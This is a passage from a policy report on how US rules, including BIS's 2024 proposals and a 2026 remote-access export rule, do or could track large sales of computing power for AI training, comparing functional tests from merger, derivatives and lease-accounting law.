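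BIS did not define "acquisition" or "possession", and ownership was not part of the test. A company that buys chips and builds a cluster has clearly acquired or developed one. It is less clear whether a developer that leases every machine but never enters the building has come into possession of a cluster, or whether a host possesses its customer's chips because they are on its premises. Because "coming into possession" describes an event, a company that already held a cluster when the rule took effect could have argued that it had nothing to report, although BIS's explanation suggests that it meant to include existing clusters.

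Reports were due every quarter and had to cover activities planned for the following six months. Buyers often sign contracts before the chips exist, so the expected delivery date affected when a provider had to report. A provider expecting a cluster in five months would have reported it before delivery, but one expecting it in a year could have waited. After a company's first short notice, BIS would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

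The questions had to cover training activities, possession of the model's weights (the parameters that training produces), safety test results and other matters of safety or national security. The list did not mention a cluster's customers. It was open-ended, so BIS could have asked about them, but a provider could have complied with the written rule without naming the developer that used its machines. The duty depended on what a company held, and BIS would have learned about sales only indirectly.

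### Legal authority and what the repeal removed

The January proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate dealings with foreign persons during a declared national emergency. Presidents Trump and Biden each used that power in an executive order. Visual Compliance's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* quotes the official summary, which traces customer identification to the order Trump signed in January 2021 and the training reports to Biden's 2023 order. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) traces the duties concerning foreign resellers to Biden's order as well.

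In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports and the reseller duties. The revocation left the 2021 order in place, so the department could probably still finish the customer identification rules, but it does not seem to have done so. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists the proposal as "processing consultation" and shows no step after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024. That tracker is unofficial, but FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) also shows no final rule.

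BIS based the September proposal on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president prepare American industry to supply the country's defence, and section 705 lets the president demand reports and records from any person, including for studies of what industry can do. BIS argued that makers of military equipment would need advanced AI models, so the government had to know who was building the models and how reliable the models were.

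The repeal removed the instruction to write this rule and the source of its thresholds, but left in place the act and BIS's delegated power to use it. BIS appears never to have issued a final version, and it would have to redraft the proposal because the text cites the revoked order throughout. BIS had already shown that it could collect similar information without a new regulation when it sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop large models.

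### How the two proposals would have treated each form of contract

The table applies to a US seller, a model large enough to count under the January proposal, and a cluster above the September threshold. The US buyer in the table has only US beneficial owners and buys for its own use.

| Form of contract | January proposal, foreign buyer | January proposal, US buyer | September proposal, report on the cluster |
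|---|---|---|---|
| List-price cloud | Provider | Nobody | Provider |
| Reserved capacity | Provider | Nobody | Provider |
| Dedicated cluster lease | Provider; unclear if the lessor only finances the chips | Nobody | Company that acquired the cluster; possibly the lessee too |
| Hosting of buyer-owned chips | Probably nobody | Nobody | Buyer, if a US person; possibly the host |
| Outright chip sale | Nobody | Nobody | Buyer, if a US person and the chips form a large enough cluster |

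Under the September proposal, a developer that was a US person would also have had to report any run above 10²⁶ operations, whichever contract it used. For a large cloud purchase, BIS would have received reports from both the developer and the provider. It could have checked whether the provider's cluster was big enough for the run the developer described, but only if it could find out which cluster the developer had used.

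Hosting is the hardest case under the January text. A host that supplies only space, power and cooling does not seem to provide "fundamental computing resources". In another of the proposal's examples, a US company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in a third company's building. The US company must report, and the example places no duty on the building's owner. But the definition of IaaS includes networks, so a host that also ran the network between the machines might have been covered. A foreign developer that placed its own chips in an American data centre and operated them itself could probably have trained a large model without anyone reporting it.

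Neither proposal required chip suppliers to report sales, although a supplier learns of a planned cluster earlier than almost anyone. In its submission *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, asked BIS to set up a chip registry to track large concentrations of hardware. Depending on its design, a registry could have covered the last row of the table and the clusters just below the threshold.

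### What the public comments said

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include cloud companies, web hosts and data centres, asked the department to withdraw the January proposal. It argued that the definition of IaaS was vague enough to include blogging platforms and cloud storage. Providers would also have to check every customer, Americans included, to find out which ones were foreign. The department had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, but the coalition cited a survey of banks in which customer reviews took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500.

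These objections are strong against a rule that applies to every account but much weaker against one limited to very large purchases. Even $4,500 is negligible on a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and lenders already examine the customers in such deals.

The coalition also said there was no evidence that identity checks would work. It quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in 2023 that such checks were unlikely to reduce foreign attackers' abuse of American infrastructure. The committee was considering criminals and spies, who need only a few servers and can easily use a false name. A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips for months has far fewer sellers to choose from and is harder to disguise, so the committee's finding is weak evidence about large training runs.

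The coalition's legal objection is more important for domestic sales. The coalition doubted that the emergency powers law allows the department to regulate transactions solely between US persons. If the coalition is right, the department could not have closed the gap for US buyers by deleting the exemption. It would have needed a different legal basis, such as the Defense Production Act or a new statute.

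The coalition complained that the proposal gave no workable standard for recognising which transactions required a training report. Almost any contract for thousands of chips "could result" in a large model, and the buyer may not have decided how to use them. The coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on a certificate from the customer. That would make compliance easier, but the provider's report would then repeat the developer's own account and be of little use for checking it.

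The comments on the September proposal were milder. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. The CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, supported the aim of safe and reliable models and proposed reports once or twice a year. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) criticized the use of computing thresholds.

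With annual reports, BIS would have lost much of the information. A developer could plan, start and finish a 90-day run between two reports, and BIS would learn of it only afterwards unless the earlier report also covered plans for the full year ahead. The burden of quarterly reporting looks modest by BIS's figures. BIS expected up to 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year for all of them, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

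US agencies normally answer comments when they publish a final rule. Neither proposal seems to have become final, so the department has apparently never responded publicly to these objections.

### Reporting on domestic sales today

A US compute provider does not appear to have any general duty to report to a public authority when it sells capacity to a US developer for use in the United States. The state laws and federal bills on large training runs put their duties on developers. The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is a licensing requirement for certain exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of advanced chips (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Narrower duties may exist, for instance in government contracts.

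US accounting rules require listed companies to tell investors when one customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, though not necessarily to name the customer. Outsiders know from such disclosures how much CoreWeave has depended on a few buyers. The disclosures cover amounts of money, not chips or training runs, and a privately held provider may publish nothing.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires the developer to give notice. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year on matters such as energy and water use. A site large enough for frontier training would far exceed that threshold. The reports can help an authority locate large sites, but operators do not have to identify their customers or what those customers run. Member states may ask for more.

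BIS could probably question American sellers without waiting for Congress if it could connect the questions to national defence. It could use a survey under the Defense Production Act to ask the largest providers how many chips they had supplied, to whom and for how long. The answers would normally be confidential, and BIS would have to repeat the survey to keep up with new contracts.

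## Defining a compute sale by what the buyer obtains

Lawmakers can define a compute sale by the type of contract or by its function. A definition by contract type lists the arrangements that count, such as cloud services, leases or sales of chips. A functional definition depends on what the buyer obtains and controls, whatever the parties call the contract. The two give the same result for most purchases, but differ when a buyer can get the same computing power through an arrangement that is not on the list. Under the January 2024 proposal, for example, a foreign developer could have done this by placing its own chips in an American data centre.

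US export controls long depended on the type of transaction. A company needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese customer. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. A Chinese developer that could not buy 10,000 chips could therefore apparently rent them in a third country.

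### Why the type of contract is a weak trigger

Governments want to know about large compute purchases mainly because the buyer might train a powerful model. The argument for a functional definition starts from this concern. A rule with another purpose, such as protecting investors, could reasonably depend on other facts.

What the buyer can train depends on how many chips it gets, how fast they are, how long it has them and whether it can choose what they run. The name of the contract changes none of these, though its form can matter in other ways. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, whereas nobody can take back exported chips. That may justify stricter export controls on chips than on rentals, but it does not justify leaving rentals out of a reporting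 rule, because a customer may finish a training run before the provider cuts it off.

The argument also assumes that buyers can switch between forms, and export controls provide some evidence that they do. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers as BIS tightened its controls on chips for China, and that data centres in the region rented computing power to Chinese customers. Some of the chips were probably smuggled into China instead. The evidence is also weaker for reporting rules, because those customers faced a ban and a report is much less of a burden. Changing the form of a deal can affect tax, ownership and the lenders' security, so few developers would restructure a contract worth billions of dollars just to avoid paperwork, though a developer might do so to hide the size of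 its next training run.

Legislators would also have to know the contract forms in advance. Large compute contracts still have no established market standard, so a list could soon be out of date. A catch-all category would help, but it would need a functional definition of what the unlisted contracts have in common with the listed ones.

If this is right, a list of contract types will miss some of the purchases that matter, and a buyer with something to hide can structure its purchase to fall outside the list. But a list is easier to apply, and any uncertainty created by replacing it would burden honest companies. The same trade-off has arisen in merger, derivatives and accounting rules.

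### Merger law and the substance of a deal

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the US antitrust agencies before completing large acquisitions. If a transaction is arranged to avoid the notice, 16 CFR 801.90 requires the agencies to disregard the arrangement and apply "the act and these rules to the substance of the transaction" when deciding whether a filing was due (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). In one of the regulation's examples, a buyer acquires a chain of twenty hardware stores through five contracts of $12 million each, completed on five successive days. Each contract is below the filing threshold, but the rule treats them as one purchase.

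Canon used a more elaborate arrangement to acquire Toshiba's medical equipment business. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended in March 2016, which left too little time to file and wait for clearance. Canon paid $6.1 billion for a non-voting share and options, while a newly formed company took the voting shares for a nominal payment. Canon filed later and exercised its options in December. The agencies argued that Canon had owned the business in substance since March, because the new company would neither lose nor meaningfully gain if the value of the business changed. Canon and Toshiba settled in 2019, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). The FTC, one of the two agencies, notes that the rule applies even if an arrangement only delays a filing.

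Compute deals can separate ownership from risk in a similar way. A financing company may hold title to a cluster while the developer uses all of it and guarantees its value at the end of the lease. An authority that looked only at title would attribute the chips to the financing company, which trains no models.

However, the regulation could not extend the act to things the act does not cover. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a maker of inference chips, and hired many of its key employees. The companies apparently did not file. The FTC's staff has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the HSR rules, and hiring people does not require a filing either. Two senators suggested that the deal might have breached 801.90. The law firm HSF Kramer disagrees, because the deal had economic substance and the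 agencies have used the rule only against clearer subterfuge. The firm advises companies on such deals and favours a narrow reading, but it argues persuasively that if the act does not cover what the buyer obtained, applying the act to the substance of the deal still does not require a filing.

A compute rule limited to sales of chips would have the same problem. An anti-avoidance clause could cover a sale disguised as a rental, but a genuine rental would remain exempt no matter how much computing power it supplied.

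### Derivatives law and the label on a contract

A swap is a contract in which, typically, two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate or the price of oil. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for commodities law counts as a swap "any agreement, contract, or transaction" that meets one of several descriptions. The description that depends most on what a contract does covers contracts that transfer "the financial risk associated with a future change" in a price or other value without also transferring ownership of an asset that carries the risk. The statute also names 22 kinds of swap and adds anything "commonly known to the trade as a swap". Congress combined a test of what a contract does with a list, which gives most parties a quick answer and still covers new products.

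Congress also ordered the CFTC, in the U.S. Code's *Authority to define terms*, to extend the definition of a swap to transactions structured to evade the law. The CFTC's definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes any contract that the parties have "willfully structured to evade" the swap rules. A separate regulation, *Anti-evasion* (17 CFR 1.6), prohibits activities outside the United States that "willfully evade or attempt to evade" them. It states that the "form, label, and written documentation" of a deal "shall not be dispositive", and the same is true under the swap definition. An authority can therefore consider what the parties called their contract, but cannot rely on the name alone.

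Such a wide definition also covers things that nobody meant to regulate. Another statutory description includes any payment that depends on an event with a potential commercial consequence. That describes most insurance policies, so the regulators had to write a separate exemption for them. Read literally, it also describes Nvidia's promise to pay CoreWeave for capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to others.

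Ordinary compute contracts are probably not swaps. The statute excludes sales of nonfinancial commodities for later delivery if the parties intend physical settlement, and a developer that reserves chips expects to use them. This reading assumes that computing power counts as such a commodity and that supplying it counts as delivery. If so, the reporting rules for swaps may cover a bet on the price of chips but not a contract to use them.

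### Lease accounting and control

Accounting rules have a more direct test of what a customer obtains. Under IFRS 16, the international standard for leases, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer "the right to control the use of an identified asset" for a period in return for payment, according to the IFRS Foundation. *Topic 207*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, says control requires both the right to substantially all the economic benefits from using the asset and the right to direct how it is used. Grant Thornton's *IFRS 16 definition of a lease* explains that in a service contract the supplier controls the assets, so the customer has no leased asset to recognise in its accounts.

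Control works well as a test for compute because it does not depend on who owns the machines, but the requirement of an identified asset works less well. In an example from the IFRS Foundation, a customer has the use of ten particular rail cars for five years, and the supplier can replace them only for service or repair. The contract is a lease of the cars but not of the engine that pulls them, because it does not specify an engine. Similarly, according to the online guide *Identifying a Lease (IFRS 16)*, a share of a pipeline's capacity, such as 30%, is not an identified asset unless it is almost all of the capacity.

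Suppose a provider has 40,000 identical chips at one site. One customer has the right to use 10,000 particular chips for a year, and another has the right to use any 10,000 that the provider selects each day. The first contract probably contains a lease. The second might not, because the provider can move the customer between machines and may save money by doing so. If the provider had nothing to gain from swapping them, the second contract might also contain one. The IFRS Foundation's *Definition of a Lease* reports that the IFRS committee that interprets the standard considered a contract for interchangeable batteries. The committee concluded, at least provisionally, that each battery was an identified asset because the supplier would not benefit from substituting it.

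This difference matters to accountants because it affects which assets belong on the customer's balance sheet. It has little to do with training, since both customers can use 10,000 chips for a year. A compute test should therefore keep the requirement of control and drop the requirement that the parties identify the machines.

### A candidate test for compute

This report derives the test below from these three models, none of which contains it. A legislature would have to fill in the numbers.

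| Element | What an authority would establish | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | How much computing power the buyer can use at one time | Size thresholds in merger law |
| Exclusivity | Whether the seller must keep that capacity available for the buyer or can give it to others | Right to substantially all the benefits of a leased asset |
| Duration | How long the buyer can use it | Period of use in lease accounting |
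| Control | Who decides what the chips run, either directly or by ordering a particular result | Right to direct the use of a leased asset |
| End customer | For whose benefit the chips run | Substance of the transaction in merger law |

Amount and duration together give a quantity of compute. A buyer with 10,000 chips for 90 days has 21.6 million chip-hours, the same as a buyer with 2,500 chips for 360 days. Exclusivity determines how much of the promised capacity to count in advance. If the seller can withdraw half of the chips at short notice, the parties would report the guaranteed half when they sign and any use of the rest afterwards. If the rules covered only exclusive capacity, they would exempt a customer that used a huge amount of spot capacity.

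A buyer is purchasing compute if it controls the computing, rather than just receiving a product that requires it, such as a weather forecast. An authority would attribute the compute to the end customer. Price, ownership and the contract's title are not part of the test, but they could still be useful evidence, particularly where the parties have described the deal differently to an authority and to their lenders.

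BIS separated these roles in its AI Diffusion Rule, which it published in January 2025 and has since rescinded. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule acknowledged that different companies may own a data centre, guard it, own its computing equipment, manage its digital security and have access to the compute. Under the candidate test, the company with access matters most.

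### Hard cases

The control element is hardest to apply when a seller trains a model to order. The buyer supplies data and a specification and receives the finished model, but never logs in to a machine. An accountant would probably call this a service, because the seller operates the chips and makes most of the technical decisions. For oversight purposes, though, the buyer has obtained what it would otherwise have used rented chips to make, so the control element has to include ordering a particular result.

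BIS used similar language in May 2025, when it warned about training models "for or on behalf of" companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. This wording would cover an order for a custom model but not a licence for a model the seller had already trained. Many deals will fall between the two. If the seller trains a general model, adapts it for one buyer and keeps the right to sell the original, the buyer should be the end customer only for the adaptation. If both companies keep the full model, an authority would need to know about both, but it should count the training run once.

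Classifying a chain of resellers is easier than investigating one. Suppose a provider sells capacity to a cloud company, which sells it to a broker, which sells it to a developer. Only the developer decides what runs, so the test attributes the compute to the developer and counts it once. If the broker instead divided 30,000 chips among 300 unrelated customers, each would have 100 on average, and probably none would be near a threshold.

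Merger law would treat some of these resellers differently. In the late 1980s, investors who wanted to buy shares without alerting the target company had investment banks buy and hold them for a time. The investor could then require the bank to sell it the shares, or the bank could require the investor to buy them. The agencies treated the banks as the investors' agents. HSF Kramer lists an agent with no economic interest beyond its fee as a sign of avoidance. A broker that buys chips on a developer's instructions resembles those banks, but one that buys at its own risk and looks for customers later does not. The compute test covers both because it depends on who uses the chips, not on why the broker bought them.

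The new BIS rule covers indirect access through an intermediary, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), but the provider still needs intermediaries to pass along information about the final user. Checking every customer's customers would be expensive. Swap law has a cheaper method for certain public utilities. A company may rely on a utility's written statement about its status and the purpose of the swap unless the company has information that would make a reasonable person doubt the statement, and it must keep the document. A compute seller could similarly rely on a reseller's certificate. Like the certificates that cloud companies requested in 2024, this would not independently verify the developer's account, but it would put a named company on record at each stage of resale.

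Jointly owned companies show why ownership is a poor guide. HSF Kramer describes a new company in which two firms each hold 49% and an unrelated investor holds 2%. Nobody has half, so under the HSR rules the company has no parent whose size counts towards the filing test. HSF Kramer considers this lawful if the owners have no plan to buy out the investor. In 1987 Beazer, a British construction company, bought shares through a partnership with no majority partner. It had arranged in advance to acquire its partners' shares, and it paid a $760,000 penalty.

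BIS has used a different ownership test, under which a company falls under export restrictions if one or more restricted companies together own at least 50% of it. In November 2025, BIS suspended that rule for a year, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). Adding the owners' stakes together would cover the 49/49/2 company if both main owners were restricted, but it would not show which of them used the chips.

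Under the compute test, each owner would report the capacity it had a right to use. Suppose two developers own the company and share its 20,000 chips equally. If each uses 10,000 chips throughout the year, each gets 87.6 million chip-hours. Each gets the same amount if they take turns using the whole cluster for six months, although each could then complete a large run in about half the time. If the agreement sets no shares, either owner might use everything, and an authority would have to attribute the full capacity to both until it received records of actual use. This would count the same chips twice, which would be acceptable in a warning system but would make national statistics misleading.

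Payment in shares is easier to handle. A developer might give a cloud company 10% of its stock, and no cash, in return for three years' use of a cluster. The test does not include price, so this purchase counts just as a cash purchase would. Under a threshold based on spending, somebody would have to value the shares, which is hard when the developer is a private company, and the parties would have a reason to choose a low figure. Credits are harder to handle because the amount of compute that $1 billion of credits buys depends on later prices and on the chips the developer selects. The parties could report an estimate at first and the actual quantity when the developer uses the credits.

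Buying inference in bulk usually falls outside the test. The customer's software sends requests through an application programming interface (API) to a model that the seller runs, and the seller chooses both the model and the machines. The January 2024 proposal made a similar distinction in its definition of cloud services. If the seller reserves chips for one customer and lets that customer load any model or program, the customer has rented a cluster, even if the contract calls the product an API.

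Ordinary API use is also a less likely way to obtain compute on the scale of frontier training, because a customer would have to process so many tokens. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. A customer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would have to process about 125 trillion tokens to use 10²⁶ operations, nearly ten times as many as the developer used to train it. Large businesses may eventually buy that much. The purchase would matter for training if the customer used the model's answers as synthetic data, but a duty on the developer that trains the new model can cover this more precisely than a report from the API seller.

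### A developer that builds its own cluster

A developer that builds and operates its own cluster has everything the test is meant to detect. It has exclusive use of a large amount of capacity for years, decides what runs on it and is the end customer. But no one has sold it compute, so a rule that applies when one company supplies compute to another would not cover it, even with a lower threshold.

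An anti-avoidance clause would not help either, because building a data centre is an ordinary business decision, not a disguised purchase of cloud services. All three models have the same limit, since a swap and a lease each need two parties and the HSR rules exempt transactions within a single corporate group. A developer could create a contract by putting the cluster in a subsidiary and renting it back, but the group would obtain nothing new. A rule that covered this contract but exempted a cluster held by the parent would again depend on legal form.

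The developer usually buys chips, so lawmakers could treat a large chip sale as a supply of compute. Reports of these sales would reveal part of the hardware the developer owns, but not chips delivered before the rule took effect. They could also miss a developer that designs its own chips, because it may buy only manufacturing services. The chip supplier would not know which machines the developer later connected or used for training.

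Egan and Heim deal with this by defining a compute provider as an entity that provides access to computing power, which can include a company that supplies its own developers. They suggest that large technology companies could monitor and record their internal use once their capacity was large enough to exceed the threshold. Heim and colleagues later proposed something similar, counting internal supply as provision. Either approach would work, but the duty would then depend on having or using compute, not on selling it. Lawmakers could get the same result more plainly through a duty to report large clusters, as BIS proposed in September 2024, or through a duty that applies to the training run.

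The gap affects few companies. Egan and Heim observe that AI's computing needs make it impractical for most developers to build their own data centres. Some of the largest developers can, however, and a rule that covers only sales would give the others a small additional reason to build their own.

### Making the answer predictable

The main objection to a functional definition is that hard cases require judgement. Honest companies may not know whether they have to report, and they will pay lawyers to find out. An authority also gains discretion, which it could use inconsistently. HSF Kramer concede that a clear test for avoidance is difficult to state even in merger law, where the agencies have had decades of practice.

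A clear numerical threshold removes most of this uncertainty. A university renting 200 chips does not need to know whether its contract resembles a lease. The rules also need to stop buyers from dividing a purchase to stay below the threshold. US banks must report large cash transactions, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Structured transactions* prohibits anyone from structuring transactions to evade those reports. A similar prohibition could support the rules for adding split compute purchases together. It should not apply to a developer that really buys fewer chips. HSF Kramer makes the same point about mergers priced just below the filing threshold, since the buyer has not acquired anything above it.

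If a reporting rule combined a threshold and an anti-avoidance clause with a simple list of contract types, it might miss deals that were structured for reasons unrelated to reporting. The FTC's staff explained after the Canon case that a structure is an avoidance device if the benefit the parties seek comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba had a legitimate need for money, but it got the money early only because the parties had delayed the filing. If the benefit has nothing to do with the filing, such as a tax saving, the staff does not regard the structure as avoidance. Companies often set up special-purpose owners of data centres for financing reasons. Under the staff's test, such a deal would not be avoidance, so it would escape reporting if its form was missing from the list. A functional definition covers it without anyone having to prove a motive. The threshold should therefore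 apply to the compute the buyer obtains, and the clause should deal with attempts to disguise that amount.

Safe harbours can settle common cases by setting conditions under which a company can be sure that a rule does not apply. The swap rules' safe harbour for insurance requires, among other things, that the policyholder carry a real risk of loss and that the policy limit payment to the value of that risk. It also names familiar products such as life and health insurance. A compute rule could exempt API access to a model that the seller offers to many customers, or exempt building owners who do not control the machines inside. The conditions need to describe what happens in practice, or parties will copy the exempt wording into other contracts. Swap law also makes it illegal to abuse an exemption from its requirement that certain swaps go through a central clearing house (the Code of Federal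 Regulations' *Prevention of evasion of the clearing requirement*).

For unusual deals, an authority could rule before the parties sign. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *Rules & Regulations* notes that anyone unsure whether a product is a swap can ask the CFTC and the securities regulator for a joint interpretation. Large compute contracts take long enough to negotiate that a reply within a few weeks should be possible. Publishing the rulings, with names and prices removed, would also help later buyers and make inconsistent decisions easier to spot.

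Rulings are useful only if companies can rely on them. The FTC's staff withdrew informal advice from 2003 that special dividends could never be avoidance devices. Agencies need to be able to correct mistakes, but a compute authority could apply a changed interpretation only to contracts signed after it announced the change. Parties that remained unsure could file a report anyway. An unnecessary report takes some staff time and discloses confidential terms to the authority, but an unnecessary export licence application can delay the whole deal, so judgement is easier to accept in a reporting rule than in export controls.

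BIS recently caused much uncertainty by changing how it reads a 2023 rule. The rule restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China and did not expressly mention renting. According to the National Law Review, BIS took the position in November 2026 that those words had always covered rented compute. The new reading is more functional than BIS's earlier advice on computing services, but companies that relied on that advice may now have to defend deals they considered lawful when they signed them.

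## The 2026 US rule on remote access to advanced chips

For years BIS advised companies that renting out computing power was not an export. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Similarly, a foreign user could run software on American servers without a licence, provided the user could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

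This advice became much more important after the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) quotes the technology policy expert Paul Triolo, who says Southeast Asian companies could legally buy the chips they rented to Chinese firms.

BIS announced the remote access rule on 15 November 2026. It was an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication four days later, while BIS was still collecting comments. BIS (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

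The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if the shipper knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain foreign companies access to a large amount of computing power. It applies to exports, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. Because a company can get this access through a reservation, a lease or a reseller, the test is close to the functional definition of a compute sale described above.

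### Which chips, how much and for whom

The rule mainly covers data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. US export rules normally disregard a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company cannot rely on that allowance here if it knows of a restricted use. Such a company therefore cannot avoid the rule by putting American chips into a foreign-made server.

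The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. The threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s by the National Law Review's estimate. Only access for restricted companies counts toward it. A data centre with 100 million TPP could rent 10 million to a Chinese developer and the rest to European companies without needing a licence under this section.

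A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by signing through a subsidiary in Singapore. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, while some other law firms count 22.

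The access can be "to or for" a restricted company, so the company that signed the contract need not be restricted itself. BIS says in the preamble, which Holland & Knight quotes, that this covers a data centre whose unrestricted customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. The preamble calls these "super intelligence" models, the term a recent executive order prescribes in place of "AI". For example, a Finnish cloud company that reserves 15 million TPP for a British developer is over the threshold if the developer is training a model to order for a Chinese retailer.

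Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that providing a model is enough. The British developer might train a general model for its own business and later sell a Chinese company access to it. On a literal reading of the preamble's very broad wording, the developer would be providing a model to a restricted company, and all the compute behind that model might count, although the developer would have trained it anyway. The compute test in the previous section would not treat the Chinese company as the end customer of the training run. BIS may not intend to either, but the wording gives providers a reason to ask developers where they sell their models.

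### Linked sites and later changes of use

BIS adds up access across "linked data centres", which are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The link can be digital as well as physical. If BIS counted each site separately, a provider could stay under the threshold by serving one customer from several smaller data centres. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest.

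This works better when a provider splits its capacity across sites than when a customer splits its purchases across providers. A Chinese developer might rent 11 million TPP from each of three unconnected providers in different countries. It would have access to 33 million TPP, but none of the providers would exceed the threshold. It is unclear whether the three clusters would become linked data centres if the developer connected them itself, or how the providers would know. A reporting rule based on the buyer's total would also need to add up purchases across sellers.

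Section 744.24 also applies to chips that have already arrived. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within the country, even if the chips don't move. If the Finnish company buys chips for local customers in 2027 and wants to rent 15 million TPP to a Chinese developer in 2029, it will need a licence then. Whoever possesses the chips must get the licence, even if they played no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad.

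Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as requiring licences based on services provided using an item. This matters for multi-year compute contracts because a customer's ownership can change during the contract. If a Chinese group bought the British developer in the third year of a five-year agreement, the developer's ultimate parent would be in China, and the Finnish company would presumably need a licence to continue. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient about the need for authorization if the use changes, which makes it harder for the recipient to claim ignorance later.

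### What a chip seller has to find out

A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which, as in the January 2024 cloud proposal, includes awareness of a high probability of that use. Under a note to section 744.24, BIS expects sellers to obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers and to be able to produce it. The seller must therefore learn about its customer's customers, and the data centre may have to ask those customers whom they serve, since training a model for a restricted company also counts as a restricted use.

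The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a restricted country. This is broader than the licence test, which depends on headquarters. The checks would identify a French start-up's 10% Chinese shareholder, but the start-up's capacity would not normally count towards the 12 million. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. According to the National Law Review, BIS says the ownership check should stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

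If a data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing agreements may not give data centres the information they need about customers' activities, and both sides may have to amend them. A confidentiality clause that protects a customer's identity could now delay the provider's next delivery of chips. Katten recommends that data centres prohibit restricted use and resale in their contracts and reserve the right to audit, suspend or terminate. It also advises lenders to include export controls in their checks.

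The presumption is a clever way to get information from foreign companies that BIS could not easily inspect. It probably works best on a provider that is still expanding, because one that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose by ignoring a supplier's questions. That provider would still need a licence if it started serving restricted companies above the threshold. The presumption also does nothing about a provider that answers falsely.

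### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives online retailers and social media companies as examples and says that these uses do not pose the same national security threat. The exception does not cover any system that generates new text, images, software or other content.

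The exception depends on use, and chips are easy to switch between uses. A cluster that recommends videos during the day and trains a language model at night would not qualify. A supplier that relies on the exception must tell BIS who the customer is, how much aggregate TPP the customer receives and what checks the supplier made. These details would help BIS spot implausible claims, such as a small retailer's claim that it needs 50 million TPP for recommendations.

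Katten found a conflict between the preamble and the regulation. According to the preamble, data centres that serve recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, whereas the regulation exempts them if the supplier files the report. The regulation would normally prevail, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### BIS's reading of its 2023 control

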